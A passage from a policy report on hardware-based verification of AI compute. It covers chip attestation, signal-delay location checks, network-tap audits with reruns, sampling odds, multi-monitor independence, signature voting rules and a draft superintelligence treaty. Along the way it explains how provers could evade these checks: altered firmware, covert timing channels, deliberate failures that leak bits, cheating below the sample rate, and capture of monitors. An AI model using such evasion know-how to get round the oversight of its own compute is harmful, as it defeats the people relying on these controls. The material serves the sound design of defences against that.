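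A fixed record also makes lying riskier for the people who handle it. A second verifier can repeat a check on a hashed record years later and should get the same answer, whereas an agency that rechecks a factory chimney may find that its emissions have changed. Being able to repeat the check raises q, the chance of discovering a false report in Ortner and Chassang's model. The record could still be false from the start, so its value as evidence depends heavily on what happens inside the machine that produces it.

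### How attestation works

An attestation is a message, signed with a key inside a device, that identifies the device or the software it is running. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, already builds attestation into its products, mainly for customers who rent computers in someone else's data centre and want to know that nobody has tampered with the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) and NVIDIA describe the process as having four steps.

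1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware (its lowest-level software) carries the manufacturer's signature. It also produces measurements, which are essentially hashes of the firmware and settings.
3. When someone asks for proof, the chip signs the measurements. The request normally includes a fresh random number, which the chip signs too, so that nobody can send back an old answer.
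4. A remote server checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the firmware. It then returns a pass or a fail.

Changing a single line of the firmware would change its hash, so the chip would fail the check. A technician who took a bribe to install altered firmware would also need the chip's secret key, or a flaw in the chip, to make it pass.

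Passing attestation shows that a chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered, but not which model the chip is running or for whom. NVIDIA's monitoring service supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, not on the older Hopper generation. NVIDIA makes the chips, publishes the expected values and runs the server that checks the chips against them, so a regulator who relies on the result has to trust NVIDIA.

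### Locating a chip by signal delay

American export controls depend on where a chip is, which an attestation alone does not reveal. Timing the chip's reply to a server at a known location can help. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, so that time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

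Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds. Light covers 1,200 kilometres in that time, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and rarely take the straightest route, so the true limits are tighter.

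A slow reply proves little, because a busy network can delay any message. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near an approved site more easily than it can prove that the chip has left. This works well enough for export control, because a smuggler wants a chip in China to appear to still be in Singapore, and nobody can make a signal arrive early. An impostor near the landmark server could answer for the chip only with the chip's secret key.

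The method is also cheap. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

### Chip-location law and NVIDIA's software

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require a way to detect smuggled chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several methods that would qualify: periodic audits at the customer's site, periodic certificates from an American company that controls the chips, location checks through a landmark server, or another method that the Commerce Department accepts. An audit is only as reliable as the auditor, and a certificate depends largely on the company's own word. Of the three named methods, only the location check would supply evidence from the chip itself.

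*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department decide which option to require and give it up to a year to impose that option on exported chips. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise visits, so a company could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrived.

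Huizenga's (2026) proposed amendment to the House's annual defence bill would have the department first assess which mechanisms could work and how to encourage the industry to adopt them. In July, Senator Banks' office posted a report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), that the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act. Congress was still negotiating the final text in mid-November and expected to release it in December.

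Lawmakers have had trouble finding out whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is right, this is an example of the selective release of information that experts described to Wei and colleagues. A government that relies on evidence from the machines is still exposed to industry influence if only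 the manufacturer can say what the machines can do.

NVIDIA has since taken some steps in this direction on its own. In December 2025 it announced optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring large numbers of its chips. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use the software. The service covered more than 100,000 chips at the time. It estimates location from data that the servers report and from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

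*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the US government was scrutinising NVIDIA's compliance with export controls and had that month started requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A company that sells servers in Malaysia told Martin it would gladly install the software if that helped its customers get approval.

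The arrangement has the same weakness as an audit paid for by the client, because NVIDIA earns money from the customers it is checking. A chip found in the wrong country would also embarrass NVIDIA as well as the buyer. No law yet imposes the requirement, so NVIDIA could narrow or drop it. The company will keep sending people to customers' sites to check that the chips are there.

### Three ways to watch a data centre

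A chip can be where it should be and still be training a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check what thousands of chips are doing over several months without seeing each other's models, code or data. In its account, a verifier must confirm that the operator described its declared work accurately, and then that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres.

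One proposal, based on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, has six layers of checks. Three rely on people, such as whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and the other three are technical.

| Technical layer | What it could reveal | Main attraction | What remains unbuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Logs of the chip's own activity | The closest view of what a chip does | A way to verify a workload from those logs; open and well-tested designs, and their adoption in leading chips |
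| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | Differences between the traffic and the declared work | Some versions fit existing chips | Suitable taps; a method of showing from the traffic that a cluster did only what the operator declared |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Fits existing chips | Suitable sensors; tamper-proof enclosures; reliable estimates of how much power a given workload should use |

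Chip features could provide the most precise evidence, but they depend on the chip's supplier, which a rival state may not trust. Operators might also have to replace chips whose security was too weak. For the analysis, both off-chip layers need small computer clusters that the verifier trusts.

A data centre's power use is hard to hide but also hard to interpret. Suppose the chips draw 10 megawatts, and the declared work should need only 7. The other 3 could come from inefficient software or from a secret training run, and a verifier could not tell which without a good estimate of how efficient the software should be. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Classifiers that also use measurements such as network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but in tests where nobody was trying to fool them.

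Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible solution to every problem they identified. But they expect that a determined state could get around all three technical layers until engineers have built working versions and tested them by attacking them.

### One request through Cankaya's system

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed an early method of checking AI work by repeating it. Firmware on each chip would save and hash snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors would later take a sample of chips and rerun parts of the training those chips had done. Shavit suggested rerunning it on a neutral cluster that both sides trusted.

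A working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), tries to do without such a cluster. It describes a system for two rival states, such as the United States and China, that each have to prove what their own data centres are doing and verify what the other's are doing. Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government working with all its companies to cheat, and that the verifier is another government trying to steal the prover's secrets. No official in the prover's country needs to be honest for the system to work. Nobody has built it yet, although many of its parts exist.

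Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot in one of the monitored data centres. The question arrives through an optical fibre, and the answer leaves over the same link. A splitter, which is little more than two strands of glass melted together, copies the light to a network tap. The tap is deliberately simple. It cuts the data into blocks and hashes each one, without identifying whether a block contains a question, an answer or a software update.

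Only the hashes leave the site. The prover receives the same hashes as the verifier and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent nothing else. The tap does not send timestamps, because someone could hide information in their last digits. The prover keeps the original data, along with a list of what each group of hashes contains.

Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link into a sealed auditing environment inside the prover's data centre. The prover must supply the data behind those hashes and the settings needed to repeat the calculation. The environment contains at least three small computer clusters, from the prover, the verifier and a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reconstructs the question and the answer, and reruns the model to see whether it gives the same answer.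 It then checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the user was doing something the agreement forbids.

The clusters compare their verdicts before releasing anything. If they agree that there was no violation, both sides receive a short message that by default contains little more than the hashes they checked. If they agree that the prover broke a rule, the message can identify the suspicious hashes. A prover that cannot produce data matching a hash has failed the test. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the environment and the parties investigate.

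The rerun has to match the original exactly. This is difficult because AI chips round their results after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The prover therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya reports reproducing the calculations of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, in this way.

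A reader of the draft replied that imposing the same discipline on every training run would be extremely costly and would push serious work onto computers outside the system. Cankaya suggests applying it first to the use of finished models, and auditing newly trained models until engineers can verify the training itself.

### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

A single chip that both governments trusted would make this much simpler, but nobody knows how to make one. Researchers have hidden malicious circuits in a chip by altering only the impurities in its silicon. This leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to see, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

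Cankaya's solution is to let each side use its own cluster and monitor what the other's cluster sends. If the prover's cluster approved a forbidden workload, its result would differ from that of the verifier's cluster, so the verifier would detect the lie. To prevent theft, the prover can read everything the verifier's cluster tries to send and compare it with its own cluster's results. A message containing a stolen secret would not match, so it would be blocked.

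The verifier's machine might still hide information in tiny changes to the brightness or timing of its light. To prevent this, the prover's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and sends it out again as new light, and a splitter returns a copy so that the verifier can confirm that the message is unchanged. A machine could still leak a single bit of information by failing on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many failures to tolerate.

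Both sides still have to trust the glass splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures. These have no software and cannot calculate anything, so inspectors can examine them under a microscope or swap one out at random and take it to a laboratory.

A verifier may not trust the fast AI chips it needs for the rerun, which it may have had to buy abroad. Cankaya would put a very simple device in charge of them. The device gives the chips the question but withholds the answer the prover claims to have produced, because a compromised chip could simply repeat it. The chips then have to do the calculation, and the device compares their answer with the prover's.

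The protection comes from the two sides' opposed interests. If a state ran this system on its own companies, one cluster would belong to the company and another to the regulator. Their agreement would mean little if the same government had captured both. The third cluster helps only if its owner is outside that government's reach.

### How a small sample catches cheating

Rerunning every request would take about as much computing power as the original work, so the verifier checks a random sample. If a share p of all workloads is illicit and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one illicit workload is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1% and 5,000 samples, that chance is about 99.3%.

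| Workloads checked | 1% illicit | 0.1% illicit | 0.01% illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 99.3% | 39.3% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 63.2% |

These figures barely depend on the total number of workloads. Five thousand samples are as informative about a billion requests as about a million, which makes the approach practical for very large data centres. The prover has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick, and the hashes ensure that it does.

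The formula assumes that a check always detects an illicit workload. If it detects only one in five, the chance of catching something in 5,000 samples falls from 99.3% to 63%. Sampling is also poor at finding rare events. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that handle about 17 billion requests a day. If ten of those requests helped someone build a weapon, 5,000 samples would have about a three-in-a-million chance of including one. Sampling is better suited to finding a secret training programme or the systematic use of a forbidden model than to finding a few dangerous conversations.

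Software errors can also hide cheating. If one check in a thousand fails because of a software error, 5,000 daily samples from an honest prover will produce about five false alarms a day. A prover that cheats in one workload out of a thousand adds about five more alarms, and can blame them all on the software. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the usual rate of faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate them. Readers of the draft pointed out that false alarms are most likely where the system uses AI to judge what a request was for, because that is less clear-cut than checking whether two hashes match.

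Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed clusters. They prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result and reveal nothing else about its inputs. In one test, a single AI chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day, and a day without failures would give 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of requests were illicit. Larger models would take more computation. These proofs also work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet made one reproduce the exact rounding of an AI chip.

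### When the risk of exposure is enough

No system will stop every attempt to cheat, but the risk of being caught can deter some opponents. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied "covert adversaries", who are willing to cheat but not to be caught. Cankaya applies the idea to provers, arguing that such a prover has no reason to cheat if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure is greater than the gain from cheating.

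Suppose that secretly training a model is worth 100 to a government. If the chance of detection is 99.3%, the penalty needed to deter it is only a little more than 100. If the verifier checks only 100 workloads, the chance falls to 9.5% and the penalty has to be more than 1,050. The factory's inspector made the same calculation when he compared a bribe with his average loss from lying. It has the same weakness here, because if nobody punishes the cheat, the penalty is zero at any rate of detection.

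Repeated checks make cheating harder to hide. At 1,000 samples a day, a prover that cheats in one workload out of a thousand has a 37% chance of going undetected on the first day, but less than a 1% chance of going undetected for five days. It could cheat less often, which lowers both the risk and the reward. The verifier therefore has to decide how much cheating would matter and choose a sample large enough to detect it. Cankaya's draft doesn't settle how much cheating would matter for AI.

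The condition also fails if the gain is very large. A government that expected a secret model to give it a decisive military advantage might accept exposure, or stop hiding once it had the model.

### What is ready and what is still research

Ansari reviewed the proposals for governing AI through hardware, grouped them into 20 mechanisms, and rated how close each was to use in April 2026. Some mechanisms appear at two levels of readiness because a simple version exists but a tougher one does not. The table gives the main examples.

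| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' billing and usage records; rough power monitoring; customs data; on-site inspection; export controls |
| Needs engineering but no new science | Identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; a register of chips; attestation with existing commercial hardware |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations; attestation of what a chip is computing; proof of how a developer trained a model; attestation that withstands a hostile state |
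| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several parties' signatures; limits on networking built into the chip |

The mechanisms in the top row depend heavily on people. Cloud records come from companies paid by the customers they report on, and inspections and export controls depend on officials. The tools that would do most to replace a person's word are in lower rows. Location checking has probably advanced since April, as NVIDIA now uses signal delay to locate customers' chips, but attestation of the work those chips do has not reached the market in a form that a treaty could rely on.

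Counting a chip's operations illustrates the gap. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for this, and a regulator could in principle use them to check a threshold such as 10^26 operations. But engineers designed them to find faults, and an operator who controls the firmware may be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions of such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A programme that started in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Cankaya favours network taps partly because operators could add them to existing data centres, ideally within months.

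### Guards, keys and readers

Even Cankaya's system needs guards to watch who enters the data centre, what equipment they touch and whether the cables still run through the taps, because a single unmonitored cable could carry work in and out unseen. Cankaya suggests cameras, sensors and guards from different backgrounds who watch one another. A company could bribe the guards too, but a second guard can check the first more easily than one auditor can check another, because whether a cable is in place is a much simpler question than whether a developer manages its risks well.

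Someone also has to protect a chip manufacturer's signing keys and expected values, because whoever controls them could make altered firmware pass on every chip that relies on them. Bribing an inspector, by comparison, gets a company one false report. A government with authority over the manufacturer might secretly demand that it make altered firmware pass, which would be an extreme form of common-cause capture. Cankaya's design reduces the danger by giving each side its own machines, though each government still has to protect its machines from insiders.

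Finally, a person has to read the results and act on them. In NVIDIA's service, the result of each check appears on the customer's dashboard, and it helps the Bureau of Industry and Security only if an official asks for it. In Cankaya's system, a captured verifier could stop sending challenges. But the hashes would remain, so a more honest successor could challenge records from years before, and a prover that had deleted the data would fail the test.

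## The case for making rival parties check each other

A captured verifier can ignore the hashes it holds. If several verifiers hold the same hashes, a cheat has to capture all of them, which is harder when their interests differ. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points to the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which made each side responsible for checking the other. An American inspector did not have to be unusually honest, because his government wanted to find any missile the Soviets had hidden.

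Supporters of this approach argue that it can work without assuming any particular monitor is honest, as long as at least one has a reason to expose a violation and is free to report it without the others' consent.

### How many monitors have to fail

Suppose four monitors check the same data centre, and each has a 30% chance of being captured. A captured monitor never reports a violation, and an honest one always finds and reports it. If the captures are independent, the chance that all four fail to report a violation is 0.3⁴, or 0.81%, compared with 30% for a single monitor.

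Real monitors often answer to the same people. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a common cause compromises all four at once. The probability that all four miss a violation becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0081, or about 0.107, which is about 13 times as high as without that risk.

| Monitors | Violations missed, independent captures | Violations missed, with a 10% chance of common-cause capture | Compliant sites with at least one false alarm |
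|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 18.1% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.7% | 18.5% |
| 8 | Under 0.01% | 10.0% | 33.7% |

Going from four monitors to eight hardly helps, because the same pressure reaches all eight. Halving the chance of common-cause capture to 5% would cut the share of violations that four monitors miss from 10.7% to 5.8%. A regulator that can afford four more monitors would therefore do better to spend the money making its existing four more independent. Even if the shared pressure did not raise each monitor's total risk of capture above 30%, four monitors would still miss a violation 10.2% of the time.

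The last column of the table assumes that the monitors are honest but each wrongly reports a violation in 5% of inspections. With four monitors, a compliant company then faces at least one false alarm in 18.5% of inspections. Requiring two alarms before anyone acts reduces this to about 1.4%. But a violation then escapes whenever at least three of the four monitors are captured, so missed violations rise from 0.8% to about 8.4%, or 17.5% when the risk of common-cause capture is included. An agency can avoid much of this trade-off by taking a second look after a single alarm but requiring more evidence before imposing a penalty.

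Harack, Trager and colleagues make a similar calculation for technical checks in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A cheat with a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another has a 1% chance of getting past both, provided the checks are independent. A 5% chance that a single flaw defeats both checks would raise this to about 6%.

Even honest monitors miss some violations. If each honest monitor found only half of them, independently of the others, four monitors would miss 17.9% even without common-cause capture. If all four used the same test, and that test could not detect half of all violations, they would miss about 50%. Monitors therefore need different methods as well as different loyalties.

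A rival may also raise false alarms on purpose. If a single alarm is enough to get a company punished, one hostile monitor can have every compliant company punished. So an accusation needs evidence that the other monitors can test, such as a hashed record that anyone with access can rerun.

Using several monitors also makes lying riskier for each one. In Ortner and Chassang's example of the waste-dumping factory, the agency had a one-in-five chance of discovering a false report. If three other monitors visited the same factory and each was honest with probability 0.7, at least one would contradict a false report 97.3% of the time. The agency would still have to work out which report was true.

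### What makes monitors independent

Anthropic's outside evaluators, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, are separate organisations, but all three need the company's permission to see anything. Anthropic could shut them all out at once, and hiring a fourth evaluator would do little to guard against that risk. One can judge how independent a group of monitors is by looking for anything whose loss would stop all of them from working.

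Paying auditors from a common fund would end their financial dependence on the companies they audit, but it would make them all depend on whoever ran the fund. A legislature could instead pay one monitor from the state budget and a second from fees fixed by law, and allow a third funded by donations. A hostile official would then have to cut off three sources of income to defund them all.

Monitors in the same country also share a government, which may be able to order them all to keep quiet, so at least one needs its legal home, staff and records in another country. An ally may not be independent enough if it wants the same companies to succeed. A rival government is less likely to protect those companies by keeping their secrets, but it has its own reasons for wanting to see inside their data centres.

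The equipment can share a weakness too. Harack and colleagues describe how to record a data centre's work through both the chips' security features and the network traffic, so that a stolen chip key would not also compromise the network record. They also suggest that the verifier, the prover and a third party each supply a recording device, with everyone alerted automatically if the devices' hashes differ. Cankaya's system applies the same idea to the computers that rerun the work.

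If two states inspect a device one after the other, the first cannot trust it, because the second could have altered it. Harack and colleagues propose a shared facility where engineers from both sides test the device together.

Inspection teams raise a similar problem. In Lake Charles, a second local inspector would probably have had the same friends in the oil industry as the first. Inspectors from different employers, countries and professions have fewer friends in common. If they visit a site together, anyone who ignores a violation does so in front of the others. Choosing the inspectors at random shortly before a visit would also give a company less time to find out whom to approach.

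States can also send experts to inspect one another in turn. Harack and colleagues call this peer certification and give the example of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body whose members assess each other's controls on money laundering. But the inspectors' government expects to be inspected later, and may be lenient in the hope of similar treatment. Drawing the inspectors from several states, including at least one with little to gain from a lenient report, would make such a bargain harder.

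Each monitor also needs the right to publish a dissent. If a four-member team could publish only by unanimous agreement, a single captured member could block the report. In the earlier example, the team would have at least one captured member 76% of the time. With a right to dissent, the team would stay silent only if all four members were captured, which would happen 0.8% of the time.

An inspector could let the public know that they object without revealing what they saw. Harack and colleagues imagine human assessors who work inside a closed facility and send out only a yes or a no for each judgment. They also mention flags that people could see from far outside the building.

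### Signatures to continue and signatures to stop

Some of the proposed monitoring devices could also switch AI chips off, and whoever controlled the switch could use it against a competitor or a political opponent. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with such devices, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would prevent a captured official from shutting down a data centre alone, but it could also let one captured official block a shutdown that everyone else thought necessary.

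In *d/acc* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposes fitting industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that would let it run only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Consumer hardware would be exempt. Buterin would turn to this only if making companies and users legally liable for harm proved too weak. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare for dangerous AI.

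The same three signatures would keep every chip running, so nobody could authorise one data centre without authorising all the others. Buterin wants this because a shutdown that relies on legal orders is likely to gain exemptions, especially for armed forces. Bribing the signatories would also be less useful, because none of them could sell an exemption to a single company. However, they could stop a cheat only by stopping everyone, so the system would work as an emergency shutdown but not as a way to enforce everyday rules.

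Suppose three signatories each have a 0.3 probability of capture by someone who wants the wrong outcome. The captures are independent, and honest signatories always choose correctly. The table shows how often each voting rule fails.

| Rule | Chips keep running when they should stop | Chips stop when they should keep running |
|---|---|---|
| All three must sign to continue | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| All three must sign to stop | 65.7% | 2.7% |
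| Two of three must sign to continue | 21.6% | 21.6% |

If all three signatories must sign for chips to keep running, any one of them can force a shutdown. An AI company that wants to escape a shutdown then has to capture all three, while a government that wants to halt everyone's chips needs only one. If all three must sign to stop the chips, any one can block a shutdown, so the company needs to capture only one and the government needs all three. A majority rule makes both kinds of failure moderately likely.

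Accidents follow the same pattern. If each of Buterin's three bodies missed its weekly signature once in a thousand weeks, the chance of accidentally shutting down the world's industrial AI chips would be about 14% a year. Harack and colleagues raise a related danger for licences that depend on several secret keys. If the system needs all five keys, each kept in a different place, destroying any one of them blocks every future licence. They want designers to consider systems that can work with some keys missing. A grace period of a few weeks would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but it would delay a deliberate one just as long.

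Whether the parties must agree to let AI work go ahead or to stop it should depend on which mistake would do more harm. A developer can usually postpone a new training run, so it makes sense to require every party's approval before one starts. If a hospital already depends on a model, it is safer to require several parties to agree before anyone switches it off. Buterin's weekly signatures would require every party's approval in both cases, which is hard to justify outside an emergency. He also regards the scheme as temporary, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what now takes a supercomputer.

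### Who inspects, who votes and who can block

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows how these choices might look in practice. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until people know how to do so safely. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the three American state laws, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

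An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would track chips, coordinate inspections and update the limits. Its head, the Director-General, could tighten or loosen the main limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either member of the Council could veto the technical body's decisions. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), amendments would also need consensus, and a state could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice.

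Before a monitored training run could start, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve it in writing. An American company that had captured the American inspector would still need the consent of an inspector from a rival country.

Inspections of suspected secret sites, known as challenge inspections, would need the consent of the whole Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. If the Council approved one, the host would have to give access within 24 hours. Both the host and the state that asked for the inspection would have to approve the inspectors, and each country would face at most 20 such visits a year. The host could reject inspectors who are likely to be spies, but it could also reject the most capable ones. The draft provides for lists of inspectors agreed in advance, which would make it harder to object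 to someone because of what they might find at a particular site.

The draft compensates for the veto by letting each power investigate on its own. The United States and China would both use their intelligence agencies to check compliance, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned. If China kept inspectors out of a suspicious building in China, the United States could still study the building by satellite.

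The Council also appears to need consensus to decide that someone has broken the agreement, so either power could probably veto a finding against itself. But the draft allows states to act on credible evidence without waiting for the Council. They could start with sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force, with the Council reviewing such action for compliance with the treaty. A deadlock would therefore leave the decision to whichever state was willing and strong enough to act, which is a concern if the treaty is meant to prevent war.

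Under the 2025 draft, auditors from the United States and China would watch researchers from inside selected high-risk organisations. *Article IX* of a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would instead use auditors from a single international agency, the ISIA. One agency would be simpler to run and might look fairer to smaller countries, but a cheat would need to capture only one institution.

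Harack and colleagues compare a wider range of arrangements and take no position on whether an international institution is desirable. They think one is most useful when three or more states need complicated rules for working together. They also distinguish direct verification, in which a foreign state or international body inspects a data centre, from indirect verification, in which it relies largely on the host's own regulator. A prover is likely to prefer indirect verification because it protects more secrets. In this report's four-monitor example, however, indirect verification brings back the common cause of failure, because a cheating government could pressure its regulator into giving every foreign verifier the same false account.

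Another of their designs is a neutral data centre that both states help to build and secure, ideally in a third country. The prover would submit its models and records, the verifier would submit its secret tests, and only the results would come out. Normally nothing else could enter or leave without both sides' agreement, though each side might keep the right to wipe the machines if someone attacked the site. The host could still seize the building. Several centres in different countries would make it harder for one host to demand favours by threatening to close its own.

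| Design | Who inspects | Who decides | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, new training runs (Scher and colleagues) | American and Chinese inspectors on site | Both inspectors | Either can stop a run |
| Draft treaty, challenge inspections (Scher and colleagues) | A team that the host and the requesting state both accept | The Executive Council, by consensus | The United States or China can stop an inspection |
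| Neutral data centre (Harack and colleagues) | Mainly automated tests that both sides have reviewed | Both states control access | Either can refuse access; the host can seize the site |
| Shared licence keys (Harack and colleagues) | Depends on the agreement | The key holders, under a voting rule | Any key holder, if the rule is unanimity |
| Weekly signatures (*d/acc*) | Random inspections of the hardware | Three international bodies | Any one can stop all industrial AI chips |

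Rivals on a two-member council can also collude. If the American and Chinese governments both wanted larger models, they could agree to raise the limits or overlook each other's violations. Other countries would bear part of the risk without a vote. The draft allows the Council to add members, and a third state that feared both powers would make a quiet bargain between them harder. Adding that state would also add another veto unless the Council stopped requiring consensus.

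The same idea can work within one country, although the parties are less independent there. Harack and colleagues suggest that a domestic regulator could build its own neutral facility and let industry and civil society groups verify it. Their proposal is meant to protect privacy, but a group that distrusts both the regulator and the companies would also make a useful monitor. It would need its own funding and the right to publish its objections, though a government that had captured the courts could still silence everyone involved.

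### Cost, leaks and deadlock

Four inspections cost about four times as much as one, but a large developer could easily afford them, since four teams the size of the one METR sent to Anthropic would need about ten people in total. It would be harder to find enough qualified people who haven't all worked for the same few companies.

A regulator can save money by sending extra monitors only to randomly chosen sites. If one site in five received three extra monitors, the total cost would be about 1.6 times that of a single monitor everywhere. Suppose a company had captured the regular monitor at ten sites and was breaking the rules at all of them. Assuming any captures among the extra monitors were independent, the chance of exposing the company at one or more sites would be about 89%. If it cheated at only one site, the chance would be 19%. Random checks are therefore much better at catching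 a company that cheats routinely than one that cheats once, so the most dangerous sites should get the full team every time.

More monitors also mean more people who could steal or reveal secrets. If each of four monitors independently had a 5% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak would be 18.5%. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information. Under their draft, inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and the technical body's staff would examine training data under supervision, with a log of what they opened.

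Closed facilities that release only a verdict offer stronger protection, since people can erase a computer's memory afterwards but, as Harack and colleagues point out, not a human assessor's. They consider banning assessors from working for governments or important AI companies for some years, and in extreme cases keeping them in isolated facilities for years, which they expect to be unworkable in most situations. Restricting what leaves the building also weakens oversight, because an inspector who may answer only the agreed questions could notice something alarming that none of them covers. The rules should therefore include a way to report an unexpected danger, even if the first message contains no details.

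Secure facilities are not yet easy to build. Harack and colleagues wrote that no civilian AI data centre was believed to be able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. Until that changes, a government has good reason to keep foreign monitors away from its most sensitive models. It can make inspections easier by keeping AI chips away from weapons and other secret equipment, so that an inspector visiting the servers learns little about anything else.

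Deadlock is the hardest objection to answer, because a party that cheats can hide behind the veto meant to protect it from its rivals. The parties can partly address this by deciding in advance what happens when they disagree. A training run can wait until both inspectors approve it, and an inspection can go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Refusing to admit the inspectors can itself count as a violation, so a state could still refuse, but the other parties would notice. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation already treats a refusal to cooperate as a possible sign of cheating.

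Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection needs the consent of both powers, and a majority vote would not change that because the Council has only two members. Letting either member order an inspection alone would be a significant change. The annual limit of 20 could prevent harassment, and penalties could still require both votes or a majority of a larger council. The United States and China might reject even this, since each would have to admit inspectors at a time its rival chose.

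## The case for protecting insiders who report to outsiders

A government that bars foreign inspectors from a data centre still needs engineers to run it. Large AI projects also need many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one would report it. Supporters of this approach conclude that insiders can bypass a captured office if they can safely reach someone outside it.

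However, staff do not decide independently, because they all hear what happened to the last colleague who complained. If one well-known firing cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the chance that anyone reports would fall to 25%. The approach therefore depends mainly on whether a company can punish staff who report.

### How an inspection exposes an informant

Anonymity only partly protects informants. Anonymous comment forms, which researchers have tried in Indonesian villages, hide the complainant's name. But if inspectors come only after complaints, the company will know from their arrival that someone talked, and often only a few people knew enough to do so.

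*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models this problem. An agency first commits to how often it will inspect companies that an insider has accused, and how often it will inspect the others. A company then decides whether to break a rule, and can threaten to punish the insider if inspectors arrive. The insider then decides whether to report. The company never sees what she tells the agency, only whether an inspection follows.

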